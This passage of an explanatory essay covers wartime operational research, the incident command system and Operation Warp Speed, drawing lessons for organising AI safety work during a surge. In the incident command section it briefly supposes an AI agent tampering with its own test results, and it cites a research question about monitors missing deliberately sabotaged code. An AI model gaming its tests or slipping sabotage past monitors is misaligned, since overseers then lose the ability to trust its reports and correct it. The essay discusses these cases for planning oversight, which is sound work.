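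According to the Air Ministry's history, however, Coastal Command had no 50-foot setting to change. Its depth charges could not explode at less than 100 feet until a new firing mechanism arrived in July 1942, nearly a year after the last of the attacks Williams analysed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the official history seems more reliable because it gives dates for the equipment.

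Nobody can now say how much of the doubling came from the shallower setting, because the explosive changed at almost the same time. Baxter, a naval historian, repeats a story that an early anti-submarine bomb fell on a British submarine by accident and broke only the wardroom crockery. Depth charges filled with Torpex, a much stronger explosive, became available in April 1942. The chance of a kill rises with the cube of the lethal radius, so a filling that increased the radius by 20% would raise the chance by about 73% with no change in depth.

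The idea was not new. A paper of December 1939 had pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked, and Coastal Command's air staff knew how much these targets mattered. In the same month an Air Ministry committee had agreed that the explosive RDX, later an ingredient of Torpex, would make a better bomb, but there was not enough of it. Williams added evidence from the command's own records of how much neglecting these targets was weakening its attacks, while the section pressed for the new explosive.

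### Why larger convoys were safer

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, with escort warships around the edge. A larger convoy has less perimeter to defend per ship, even though it might seem to offer U-boats a larger target. If the spacing between ships stays the same, the convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of that number. Doubling the number of ships therefore makes the perimeter √2, or about 1.4, times as long.

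Suppose two convoys of 40 ships have six escorts each, and the navy merges them. The combined convoy needs only eight or nine escorts to keep the same spacing between them. If it keeps all 12, it has about 40% more escorts per mile of perimeter.

Records from 1941 and 1942 supported merging convoys. Morse and Kimball sorted attacks on North Atlantic convoys by convoy size and found that a pack of U-boats sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small. Losses per attack were proportional to the number of U-boats and roughly inversely proportional to the number of escorts. U-boat losses rose with both, so the number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship lost grew with the square of the number of escorts.

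With invented losses, the gain looks like this:

| | Ships | Escorts | Ships lost in one attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each small convoy | 40 | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| Merged, with no extra escorts | 80 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| Merged, with all the escorts | 80 | 12 | 2 | 2.5% |

The U-boats also have one convoy to find instead of two. The table assumes that the pack stays the same size, and Morse and Kimball warn that their relations do not hold for very small or very large numbers of escorts or U-boats. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* also finds very little increase in losses as convoys grew from 20 to 65 ships, using Atlantic data for the same years. Very large convoys did somewhat worse, perhaps because they were slower and took longer to assemble.

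The analysts found the advantage of larger convoys by looking at the share of ships lost, because the number lost per attack did not vary with convoy size. Blackett was still cautious about so drastic a change. According to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, Blackett's final test of the recommendation was to ask which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross in.

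The authorities enlarged the convoys, and in May 1943 the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic. Morse and Kimball give the larger convoys and their extra escorts much of the credit. The Air Ministry's history credits air power first and a smaller increase in naval escorts second. Until the end of 1942, U-boats sank about 45,000 tons of shipping for each U-boat lost. In the second half of April 1943, the figure was 5,000 tons. By Morse and Kimball's own formula, doubling the escorts would cut it only to a quarter, or about 11,000 tons. Two weeks is a short period, but other things were clearly helping: new radar was coming into service, escort carriers were bringing aircraft to the middle of the ocean, and British codebreakers had regained access to the U-boats' signals in December 1942. The statistical case for large convoys is strong, but their share in the victory of 1943 is much harder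 to establish.

### The people in the sections

Coastal Command's section never had more than about 25 members, six of whom were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society. One recruit quoted by HistoryNet counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists, including an expert on oyster reproduction. The Americans also hired lawyers because they thought someone used to working with expert witnesses could master a new subject quickly.

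The scientists benefited from being new to the subject. Morse and Kimball thought that too much familiarity with an operation could be a handicap. They looked for people with curiosity, research experience and the ability to explain results to non-scientists, and found the right way of thinking most often among physicists and biologists. They were wary of the "gadgeteer", whose answer to every problem was more equipment.

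Growth did not always improve a section. Fighter Command's section took on so much routine statistical work that it had to hire more people, and its research suffered. Coastal Command gave such work to a separate statistical section. The RAF's Middle East section reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, by which time the most important period for its advice had passed.

### How much credit they deserve

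Most of the evidence comes from the people who did the work. Morse and Kimball drew chiefly on their own group's cases. The Air Ministry's history relies mainly on accounts the sections wrote about themselves after the war. Even the reports from the time need care, because Larnder told staff that when they found the command had used equipment badly, they should rewrite the report to hide this from outside readers.

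Praise from commanders isn't much better as evidence. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wrote that fighting a modern war without such a section would be "unthinkable". The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in Harris's section, told Web of Stories that its chief, Dickins, never said anything Harris did not want to hear, and that this made the section useless. The official history describes Dickins as practical and good at working with officers. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an adviser who depends on a commander's goodwill has a reason to keep it, even with direct access to him.

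The sections also made mistakes. Coastal Command's section promoted a low-level bombsight that failed and was pessimistic about the one that eventually worked. Its forecast that patrols over the Bay of Biscay would be decisive looked right in the summer of 1943, when aircraft sank 28 U-boats in three months. Then the U-boats went back to crossing submerged by day, and 70 of them crossed in October with the loss of one.

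Together, the cases suggest that armed forces in a hurry were misusing equipment in ways that could be found in their own records, and that a few outsiders with access to those records found some of the errors. The approach worked best where there were many similar operations to compare, such as patrols and bombing runs. It was much less useful for large battles, which were few and all different.

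An AI company could study how it uses its agents in the same way, since agents leave detailed records and repeat similar tasks many times. But the wartime sections worked with tools that other people had invented, such as radar and the new explosives, and seldom did basic research. Section staff could have told Los Alamos that its machine shops were badly scheduled, but they couldn't have made the plutonium gun work by finding a better way to use it.

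## How does incident command let a response grow without losing control?

The wartime scientists advised the officers, who kept command. The incident command system (ICS) organizes command itself, so that a response can grow from one crew to thousands of people without anyone redesigning it along the way. ICS has a good record on most fires, but the evidence for other emergencies is thinner and more mixed, and nobody designed the system for research.

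### From the California fires to a national standard

In 1970 wildfires burned more than half a million acres of California in 13 days and killed 16 people. The state's official timeline, FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, gives the damage as 700 structures, while Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, puts it at 885 homes. The fire agencies tried to cooperate but often worked at cross-purposes. The U.S. Forest Service's *incident command system ics* lists the reasons, none of which more firefighters would have fixed: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies had different structures and terminology, their radios were incompatible, and nobody was sure who had authority over whom. Probably the worst problem was that commanders had not made the goals of the response clear.

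In 1971 Congress paid for Forest Service research into a better system, and six Californian agencies joined the work the next year. The agencies in this joint programme, FIRESCOPE, agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the Incident Command System (ICS) in 1978, and the state forestry department followed in 1980. By 1981 the major fire agencies across Southern California were using it, increasingly for emergencies other than fires. The agencies took six years to agree on common terms and about eleven to bring the system into wide use, even though they faced wildfires every year.

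ICS became national policy in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security issued the National Incident Management System (NIMS). NIMS requires all federal responders to use ICS, as well as state and local responders who receive federal emergency funding. Federal agencies still have to follow it. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* cites the department's legal duty to use NIMS and sets minimum training for staff who might respond to an incident.

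### How the parts fit together

A response starts with one incident commander, who may do all the managing at first. As the incident grows, the commander hands parts of the job to up to four sections. Operations fights the fire or searches the building. Planning keeps track of the situation and prepares the next plan. Logistics finds people, equipment and food, while finance and administration handles costs and contracts. The commander opens a section only when it is needed and closes it afterward, so a small fire may never have a finance section.

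The commander sets objectives for each operational period, a fixed stretch of time, and the staff write a new incident action plan to meet them. Moynihan describes daily meetings and plans that cover the next 24 hours, with a shorter cycle when the crisis is changing quickly. Someone who arrives on the third day can read the current plan, find the right supervisor and start work.

Command passes from one person to another only through a formal handover, so that everyone knows whose orders to follow. A higher-ranking officer does not take command just by arriving. When hijackers crashed an airliner into the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, James Schwartz, the assistant chief of the Arlington County Fire Department, set up command within minutes. The chief, Edward Plaugher, arrived soon afterwards and left Schwartz in charge, because Schwartz had managed incidents more recently.

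When several agencies share responsibility, their commanders can form a unified command and decide together. Schwartz thought this would be too slow for the first hours at the Pentagon, so he remained the only commander. At six that evening, he met with the main agencies and explained how they would move to a unified command. When an emergency spreads over a large region, several incident commands can report to one area command.

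FIRESCOPE also developed a separate system for dividing crews and equipment between fires, since each commander wants more for their own fire. The need was clear in 1993, when the Laguna fire broke out south of Los Angeles while two other large fires were burning nearby. The commanders were so short of resources that they could not establish a successful fire line until the third day. An AI company whose safety projects share computing power would also need someone to choose between them.

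### The arithmetic of supervision

*NIMS Management*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), recommends a span of control of three to seven subordinates per supervisor, and preferably no more than five. FEMA's *ICS Principle* explains that fewer than three is generally inefficient and more than seven is generally too many for one person to manage. FEMA bases the range on experience. It calls the one-to-five ratio a guideline and accepts that good management often requires a quite different ratio.

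With a span of five, 1,000 workers need 200 first-line supervisors. Those 200 need 40 supervisors of their own, the 40 need eight, the eight need two, and the two report to one commander. That makes 251 supervisors in five layers. The total is sensitive to the span:

| Span of control | Supervisors in each layer, from the bottom | Total supervisors | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 334, 112, 38, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 505 | 7 |
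| 5 | 200, 40, 8, 2, 1 | 251 | 5 |
| 7 | 143, 21, 3, 1 | 168 | 4 |

With a span of *s*, *N* workers need about *N*/(*s* − 1) supervisors. The number of layers grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of *N*. At a span of five, 10,000 workers would need 2,501 supervisors but only six layers of them.

Incident command can grow without overloading anyone because each leader directs only a few people. Firehouse's *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations* gives an example in a quiz for fire officers. One commander directs five branch directors, who each direct five supervisors, who each direct five team leaders, for a total of 125 teams. The commander still deals with only five people, as at a much smaller fire.

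The drawback is that about a fifth of the organization supervises instead of doing the work, and a worker's discovery has to pass through several people to reach the commander. Each of them may shorten it, misunderstand it or decide that it doesn't matter. A modest-sized safety team at an AI company also could not provide 251 supervisors for every thousand agents, so each supervisor would have to oversee more agents, or the agents would have to supervise one another.

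### How well it has worked

Much of the praise for ICS comes from people who use it. In *The Incident Command System*, Cole (2000) evaluated the system's first 25 years using the views of practitioners in California, where Cole was an assistant chief in the state forestry department. According to Moynihan's summary, the most experienced commanders praised its predefined hierarchy, common terminology, modular structure, action plans and manageable span of control. They thought it was weaker at bringing in private groups and officials from outside the fire service, especially those who had never used it. Cole also warned that nobody knew how other professions would have to adapt it.

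A study that built its theory from observations of a single fire department found that ICS produced remarkably flexible and reliable organizations. Firefighters can switch roles as a situation changes, and this is easier when everyone already knows what each role involves. The finding suggests that formal structure need not prevent improvisation, though it comes from one department whose members trained and worked together.

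Moynihan compared responses to two Californian wildfires, two terrorist attacks and a hurricane, using after-action reports, interviews and testimony. The response to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, was one of the successes. The fire chief, police chief, mayor and senior FBI agent met soon after the explosion and divided the work. Fire chief Gary Marrs became incident commander and ran the rescue, while the FBI ran the crime scene and accepted that the rescue came first. FEMA initially wanted control, but Attorney General Janet Reno ordered it to assist.

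Oklahoma's emergency agency overstated the case when it later called the Oklahoma City response "ultimate proof" that ICS works, because the conditions were favourable. The damage was mostly within a 20-block perimeter, and local hospitals could treat the injured. The Pentagon attack was also a favourable case, with a single accessible site and a job much like fighting a large building fire. Commanders still struggled in both cases with outsiders who wanted to help. Oklahoma City had thousands of volunteers, and the FBI provided more than 28,000 identification badges. Construction contractors were easier to use because they organized themselves and gave responders one point of contact.

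The wildfires were harder to manage. At one point the Laguna fire burned 100 acres a minute. In the Cedar fire of 2003, which burned into San Diego, plans went out of date before there was a command structure to carry them out. According to a review of that season's fires, plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours. Many firefighters acted on their own. They distinguished "independent action", which served the leaders' intentions when command had broken down, from "freelancing", which ignored a command that was working. Commanders accepted that independent action was sometimes necessary but worried that crews who had lost faith in the command would be slow to rejoin it.

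The same review found that agencies that had trained their people in ICS down to the tactical level were decidedly more effective, both before and after a unified command was in place. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from what responders learn beforehand. But the agencies that trained more may also have been better run.

Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, was the first major crisis after the 2004 policy. More than 1,500 people died. The storm affected 92,000 square miles and knocked out telephones, police vehicles and emergency centres. At one surviving centre, hundreds of people tried to crowd into a meeting room for 50. More than 500 organizations took part in the response.

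At least three commands operated at once. The federal coordinating officer was supposed to lead the federal response alongside a state counterpart. Homeland Security also had a principal federal official, whose job was to observe and report, but the second person in that post, Admiral Thad Allen, set up a separate command and made operational decisions. The military task force was the third command, because the Defense Department holds that the president and the defense secretary are the only civilians who can command its forces. The first two commands stopped competing only when Allen also became coordinating officer in all three affected states. Many responders had not trained in the new rules.

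According to Moynihan, none of the official reviews after Katrina questioned the basic idea of ICS. That may be fair, since officials never formed a unified command and so hardly tested one. But if people treat every success as proof that ICS works and blame every failure on bad implementation, no disaster could count against the system. ICS also requires loyalty to the commander without settling who the commander should be. Four officials in Oklahoma City settled that in a short meeting, but nobody settled it in New Orleans, where the organization chart was little help.

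Other researchers are more sceptical. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) drew on nine disasters in which FEMA's search-and-rescue teams had worked. It found ICS applicable to a range of response activities, but concluded that trying to make it the organizing principle for all disaster management would probably fail. Jensen, reviewing the still scant research, also found signs that the system's usefulness may be limited. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) traces the long dispute to three causes: researchers disagree about what kind of system ICS is, they study disasters of different sizes, and agencies put it into practice differently.

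Case studies cannot show how the same disaster would have gone without ICS. At most, they suggest that ICS helps trained people who trust one another deal with an emergency of manageable size. A company that introduced ICS during a surge, to staff who had never practised it, would be in a position more like that of the responders to Hurricane Katrina than that of the responders at the Pentagon on September 11.

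### Outages, incidents and research

The system is also useful to software engineers. O'Reilly's *The Incident Management System (IMS)*, a book chapter for people who run computer systems, begins with the same Californian fires, where firefighters knew their trade but had no common way to manage a growing response. Engineers face a similar problem in a large outage, which can involve several teams that each know their own part of the software. Someone has to decide what those teams do first. Everyone can also tell when the emergency is over, because the service works again.

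An AI company could use the same arrangement for a safety incident, such as discovering that an agent had been tampering with its own test results. The division of work in Oklahoma City is a useful model. The company would want to stop the agent quickly, as the firefighters wanted to reach survivors, but it would also need to preserve the records of what the agent had done. If it decides in advance which comes first, staff won't have to argue about it during the incident.

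ICS is harder to apply to research, because researchers have to discover many of their tasks as they go. Firefighters mostly know their tasks, and ICS gets trained people to the right places to do them. An action plan for Los Alamos in the spring of 1944 would have set sensible objectives for the plutonium gun. The staff would have met many of them, but those objectives would have been worthless by July. A broader version of this objection appears on FireRescue1, a fire-service trade site: NIMS assumes people can predict and control events, which is reasonable for simple systems but not for disasters.

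The objection holds for long plans, but an incident action plan is meant to expire. Los Alamos eventually did something similar with the Cowpuncher Committee's twice-monthly reports. A research team could also write its objective for each period as a question, such as whether a monitoring tool misses deliberately sabotaged code, and let the group doing the work choose the method. The length of the period has to suit the speed of the research. If agents can run a series of experiments overnight, a weekly plan could become outdated as quickly as the plans for the Cedar fire did.

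A surge would at least allow more time to learn than a wildfire does. In earlier work on an animal disease outbreak that lasted more than a year, Moynihan found that responders had time to recover from a disorganized start, build capacity and fix their coordination problems. A crunch time of six months or a year would be closer in length to that outbreak, so a team could recover in the same way if the first weeks of confusion did no lasting damage.

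Clear authority also matters when research goes wrong, because someone has to be able to stop a favoured project and move its staff. Oppenheimer had that authority at Los Alamos, but he used it only after plutonium measurements revealed a problem that no command structure could have found on its own.

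## How did the COVID-19 vaccine programmes save years?

The review article *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop. BioCentury reports that when the US government promised a COVID-19 vaccine within months, critics replied that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. American regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese authorities shared the genome of the virus. The programmes saved most of the time by doing steps simultaneously and paying for them before anyone knew whether they would be needed. They kept the large trials that showed whether the vaccines worked.

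### One step at a time

Developers normally begin by choosing a target, a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognize. They design a candidate vaccine and test it in cells and animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials usually involve fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and mainly test safety at different doses. Phase 2 trials involve dozens to hundreds of people and test for common side effects and early signs that the vaccine works. Phase 3 trials test safety and effectiveness in a much larger group, often thousands of people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and the manufacturing process before licensing the vaccine.

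Companies follow this order partly to save money. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites two vaccine companies as saying that each phase is expensive and shows whether the next is likely to succeed. Waiting for each result saves a company from paying for trials and factories it will never need, but in a pandemic the delay does far more harm than the expense of an unused factory.

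### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense, on 15 May 2020. Its goal was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. D'Souza and Snyder's *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* puts the cost at roughly $18 billion. Totals vary with the date. GAO counted about $13 billion in commitments by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

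Some of the fastest work was finished before the programme existed. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health finalized the genetic sequence of their vaccine on 13 January, two days after the virus's genome became available to them. The first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, on 16 March.

After that, companies saved time by overlapping the trials. Officials at one company told GAO that they reviewed phase 2 data in three weeks before starting phase 3, a review that might normally take six months. Five of the programme's six companies had begun phase 3 by January 2021, all of them before finishing phase 1. At least half of the companies had started phase 1 before completing certain animal studies. Where they could, they relied on data from other vaccines built on the same platform, the underlying technology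 for producing the immune response. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its platform. Another did not look for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed.

The most expensive shortcut was at-risk investment in factories. Suppose a factory costs *C* and the vaccine has a chance *p* of approval. A company that waits pays for the factory only if the vaccine succeeds, so building early adds an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. If having doses sooner is worth *B*, building early makes sense when

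*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If a vaccine has a 30% chance of approval (an invented figure), the time saved must be worth more than about 2.3 times the cost of the factory. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that having the programme's production capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States. That is more than 20 times the cost of the whole programme, so the factories would have been a good bet even if the estimate were several times too high.

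The government also bought doses before they were made. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 each for 100 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the other five companies did. Moderna was much smaller than Pfizer and could not carry the same risks. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023) reports that the government promised Moderna up to $955 million for its trials and later up to $1.5 billion for manufacturing and delivery.

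Economists call paying for the work "push" funding and paying for success "pull" funding. D'Souza and Snyder compare the two using five imaginary vaccines that each cost $1 billion to develop and have a 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10% chance of success. Push funding for all five costs $5 billion. With pull funding alone, the company with a 10% chance needs a $10 billion prize to break even, and every successful company collects the same prize. On average 1.5 of the five succeed, so the expected cost is $15 billion. But push funding gives a company less reason to finish and may reward skill at writing proposals. If the government pays 85% of the costs directly and leaves the rest to prizes, the expected cost is $6.5 billion and each company still loses money if its vaccine fails.

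Companies also shared some of the work of running trials. The FDA set standard measures of success, so companies did not each have to negotiate their own, and Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres helped recruit volunteers for several vaccines. The FDA produced one guidance document in two weeks that would usually have taken a year, which it could do only by moving vaccines ahead of everything else it had to review.

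Supplies were harder to speed up. Staff at one factory told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, suppliers had shipped within a week. By December 2020 the government had given priority to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which lets it move chosen orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians who could install foreign equipment.

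### A scientist and a general

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the programme's scientific side, and General Gustave Perna led logistics. In an interview on the 1619 Education site, Slaoui recalled that before taking the job he asked whether anyone would interfere and whether the programme was "empowered 100%". The programme's board could make decisions without White House clearance.

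Arnold (2022), who interviewed senior officials in confidence, describes Slaoui and Perna as co-leaders. This arrangement was closer to a unified command than to the single commander of most incident command responses. It suited the work because choosing which vaccines to support took different skills from working out how to make and deliver them. While the trials were still running, Perna's staff mapped each step of manufacturing and where it might fail. They also rehearsed sending vials through the post.

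Each vaccine had its own team of government and industry specialists, according to the Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), which draws on staff interviews and a book by Paul Mango, another of the programme's leaders. Agencies had to tell the team leader before they contacted the manufacturer, so companies did not get conflicting requests from several offices. Officials stationed in the factories reported problems as they arose. Pfizer was again an exception, and the government knew less about its production than about the other manufacturers'.

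The FDA did not have to go through the team leaders. Some distance was important because the agency had to judge vaccines that its own parent department was paying for. D'Souza and Snyder point out that the agency still worked more closely with companies than usual, which in ordinary times would increase the risk of a regulator serving the industry it regulates. They think intense public attention reduced that risk in 2020.

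### What the programme did not cut

Slaoui told the Defense Department's Simunaci, in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, that his team had worked out which parts of vaccine development it could accelerate and which it shouldn't. The division looked roughly like this:

| Stage | What companies and officials compressed | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Some ran alongside human trials or relied on earlier vaccines | Every company tested its vaccine in animals |
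| Early human trials | They overlapped with later phases | Small safety trials came before large ones |
| Phase 3 | It began after a much shorter data review | Large randomized trials with endpoints set in advance |
| FDA review | Temporary authorization came before a full licence | The FDA required phase 3 evidence |
| Manufacturing | It began before the results were known | Quality rules still applied |

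Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July 2020 and enrolled 43,548 people, according to NEJM Journal Watch. An automated system assigned half at random to the vaccine and half to a placebo. The companies had decided in advance to judge the vaccine mainly by confirmed COVID-19 at least seven days after the second dose (the main endpoint). This kept them from switching to a more favourable measure once they had seen the data. Pfizer ran the trial and analysed the results itself, so an independent monitoring board also reviewed the efficacy data and the unblinded safety data, which show who received the vaccine.

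*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives the counts: 8 cases among 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 162 among 17,511 in the placebo group. Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevented:

1 − (8 / 17,411) / (162 / 17,511) = 95%

Moderna's phase 3 trial had 30,420 volunteers, well above the several hundred to several thousand that GAO gives as usual for that phase. There were 11 COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The University of Washington's *Efficacy and Safety of the MRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (2021) reports an efficacy of 94.1%.

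The trials were quick partly because the virus was spreading fast. Even so, fewer than 1% of Pfizer's placebo group became ill during the period counted in the analysis. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have seen about 16 cases in that group, and it would have needed many more volunteers or much more time. Money and organization could not have produced those cases in a country without an epidemic.

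The programme did give up long follow-up before first use. The FDA authorized both vaccines when volunteers had been followed for a median of two months, while a normal licence application includes at least six. The FDA reasoned that most side effects appear within six weeks. Some side effects are too rare for any trial to find. By early 2021, doctors had seen about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, giving one dose to each of the roughly 22,000 people vaccinated in the trial would cause about a quarter of a case on average. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. They could find such a rare problem only by continuing to monitor side effects after millions of people had been vaccinated.

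An alignment team could draw up a similar table of its own tests before a surge, when nobody is under pressure to drop the slow ones.

### Six vaccines on three platforms

The programme's six vaccines used three platforms, with two on each. Moderna's and Pfizer's carried messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions for making the virus's spike protein. Janssen's and AstraZeneca's put similar instructions inside a harmless virus. The vaccines from Novavax and from Sanofi and GSK contained the protein itself.

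The formula for parallel approaches shows how much protection the programme would lose if some vaccines failed together. The table again assumes that each vaccine has a 30% chance of success, and that the vaccines in each group all succeed or all fail together. Both the 30% figure and the groupings are invented.

| How the six vaccines are related | Calculation | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
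| All independent | 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup> | 88% |
| Three pairs | 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> | 66% |
| Two groups of three | 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> | 51% |
| One group of six | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |

The real portfolio was probably somewhere between the first two rows. Two vaccines on one platform share its weaknesses, but one can still fail alone because of a wrong dose or a bad factory. All six also targeted the spike protein. If there had been a 10% chance that the spike was the wrong target, no number of spike vaccines could have raised the odds of success above 90%.

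D'Souza and Snyder give a more realistic example, using estimates for 20 leading vaccines then in development. The four most promising each had a 29% chance of success. If they had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 75%, but three of them used the same older platform, inactivated virus, which reduced it to 63%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine that had only a 22% chance raised the total to 66%. The best portfolio therefore included a vaccine that looked worse on its own. Companies left to themselves may instead crowd into the same approach, because each has reason to pick the one with the best odds.

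The protein platform was the only one of the three that had already produced licensed vaccines, but it was also the slowest. By late March 2021 the FDA had authorized both mRNA vaccines and Janssen's, while Novavax was still waiting for its US results and Sanofi had recently started phase 2. If the government had backed only the protein platform, Americans would have waited months longer for their first doses.

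Some economists thought six vaccines were too few, and in May 2020 a group of them called for $70 billion to support 15 to 20. The last few would each have added less than half a percentage point to the chance of success, but a vaccine might prevent trillions of dollars in losses, so even that small increase could be worth billions. The Manhattan Project had supported several methods of enriching uranium for similar reasons.

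### Late doses and weaker results elsewhere

The programme was much better at developing vaccines than at predicting when it could supply them. At the launch, Slaoui forecast "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of the 200 million they were due to deliver by the end of March.

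The Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines also depended on the same contractor, so having both gave less protection against failure. Emergent BioSolutions made the bulk ingredient for each. In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's at Emergent's Baltimore plant and ruined up to 15 million doses.

Operation Warp Speed did less for treatments than for vaccines. It mostly chose drugs that already had approval or were in trials for other diseases, to help patients until vaccines arrived. Regeneron's antibody treatment was one of the better results. Its phase 3 trial began in June 2020 and led to an emergency authorization in November, according to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, a review of federally supported trials. The review found that working directly with a drug's developer had been the most successful approach, and that many other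 trial designs had run into difficulties.

A shared trial also worked in Britain. The RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, used one simple protocol in National Health Service hospitals to compare several existing drugs with usual care. By June it had found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among those on ventilators by about a third. The drugs were already available, so the trial didn't need new factories or purchase guarantees, but it did need many hospitals willing to enrol patients in the same way.

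The American programme to develop COVID-19 tests is a closer comparison with the vaccine effort, because the same government ran both. It started with $1.5 billion, supported many competing designs and led to 32 emergency authorizations and more than 840 million tests. But D'Souza and Snyder note that it used only push funding and that developers still faced an unclear path through the FDA. Home tests that could detect both COVID-19 and flu were especially slow to arrive. One company, Lucira, filed for bankruptcy on the day the FDA authorized its test, and partly blamed the long wait for authorization. The comparison suggests that regulation and purchase commitments mattered, though tests also got far less money.

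### Could it work again?

Admirers of Operation Warp Speed want to use its methods on other problems, and they broadly agree on where those methods would fail. The Institute for Progress would limit them to cases where the government can ask industry for something explicit and narrow that needs no major scientific breakthrough. Robertson and Wu want a specific goal that most of the people involved agree on, and basic research that is already established. D'Souza and Snyder look for a problem that is large, urgent and harmful to people beyond those directly affected. They think war and pandemics qualify but Alzheimer's disease doesn't, because researchers are still trying to understand its causes and cannot yet specify the product. For Alzheimer's, they would borrow only the varied portfolio and the mix of push and pull funding.

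This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because its sources are connected. The Institute for Progress employed D'Souza, funded Snyder's work and co-hosted the conference behind Robertson and Wu's memo. The Institute credits the programme with saving 140,000 American lives by May 2021, but that figure appears to come from a study that gave it as an upper estimate for all COVID-19 vaccinations. Pfizer's vaccine, the first authorized, received no federal money for development and might well have arrived at about the same time without the programme. The case for the programme is stronger for Moderna's vaccine, which was authorized a week later and relied on federal money for its trials and production.

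Arnold is more worried about what the government suspended to move so fast. By March 2021 it had committed $12.5 billion through flexible agreements that avoid many normal purchasing rules. The guide to these agreements is 53 pages long, compared with 1,988 pages for the main federal purchasing regulations. The shorter process saved time but left less public information about how contractors spent the money and gave losing bidders fewer ways to object. The programme also bypassed the body Congress set up to coordinate the response to biological threats. One defence official told Arnold that replacing health experts with Slaoui and Perna had been "the magic combination", because decisions no longer had to wait for consensus.

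D'Souza and Snyder accept that fewer checks raised the risk of waste and fraud, but think the risk was worth taking in an emergency. Arnold worries that governments facing one crisis after another may come to treat accountability as optional, but doesn't argue that the normal rules would have worked in 2020. Arnold wants governments to prepare faster rules for spending and scientific advice in advance, which seems better than deciding during an emergency which rules to ignore.

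All of them agree that the science was ready. Researchers had been developing mRNA treatments since the late 1980s, and work on SARS, an earlier coronavirus, had helped. They had also learned how to stabilize the spike protein and wrap mRNA in tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. Arnold calls it, in a sense, a lucky break that all this was available when the pandemic began.

Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, describe how OSRD's wartime research also mostly applied existing science, with atomic fission as an exception. Even so, two of its large medical efforts were not ready in time for the war. The malaria programme's best drug, chloroquine, arrived too late, and chemists never managed to make synthetic penicillin in quantity. The wounded could still be treated with natural penicillin, which another group had learned to mass-produce.

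## When does a crash programme suit a research problem?

Synthetic penicillin and chloroquine came too late for the war, but poor organization was probably not the main reason. The agency behind them, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), worked on more than 100 radar systems in the same years and under the same director. We can learn more about what a surge needs by comparing OSRD's programmes with one another than by studying the atomic bomb alone, because they shared an agency and a director but had very different results.

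### Many programmes for many users

Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, think OSRD is often a better model for a crash programme than the Manhattan Project, which people usually call for. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), they describe OSRD as many moonshots under one management. The Manhattan Project had one product and one customer, while OSRD ran dozens of programmes at once, on problems as different as rockets, submarine detection, influenza and lack of sleep, for customers including the Army, the Navy and Allied governments.

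Gross and Sampat think the United States could have used something similar in 2020. Operation Warp Speed resembled the Manhattan Project and did well with vaccines. But they point out that nobody ran an equivalent for contact tracing, school safety or managing hospital patients, and that no central body sorted good evidence from bad among the many new papers.

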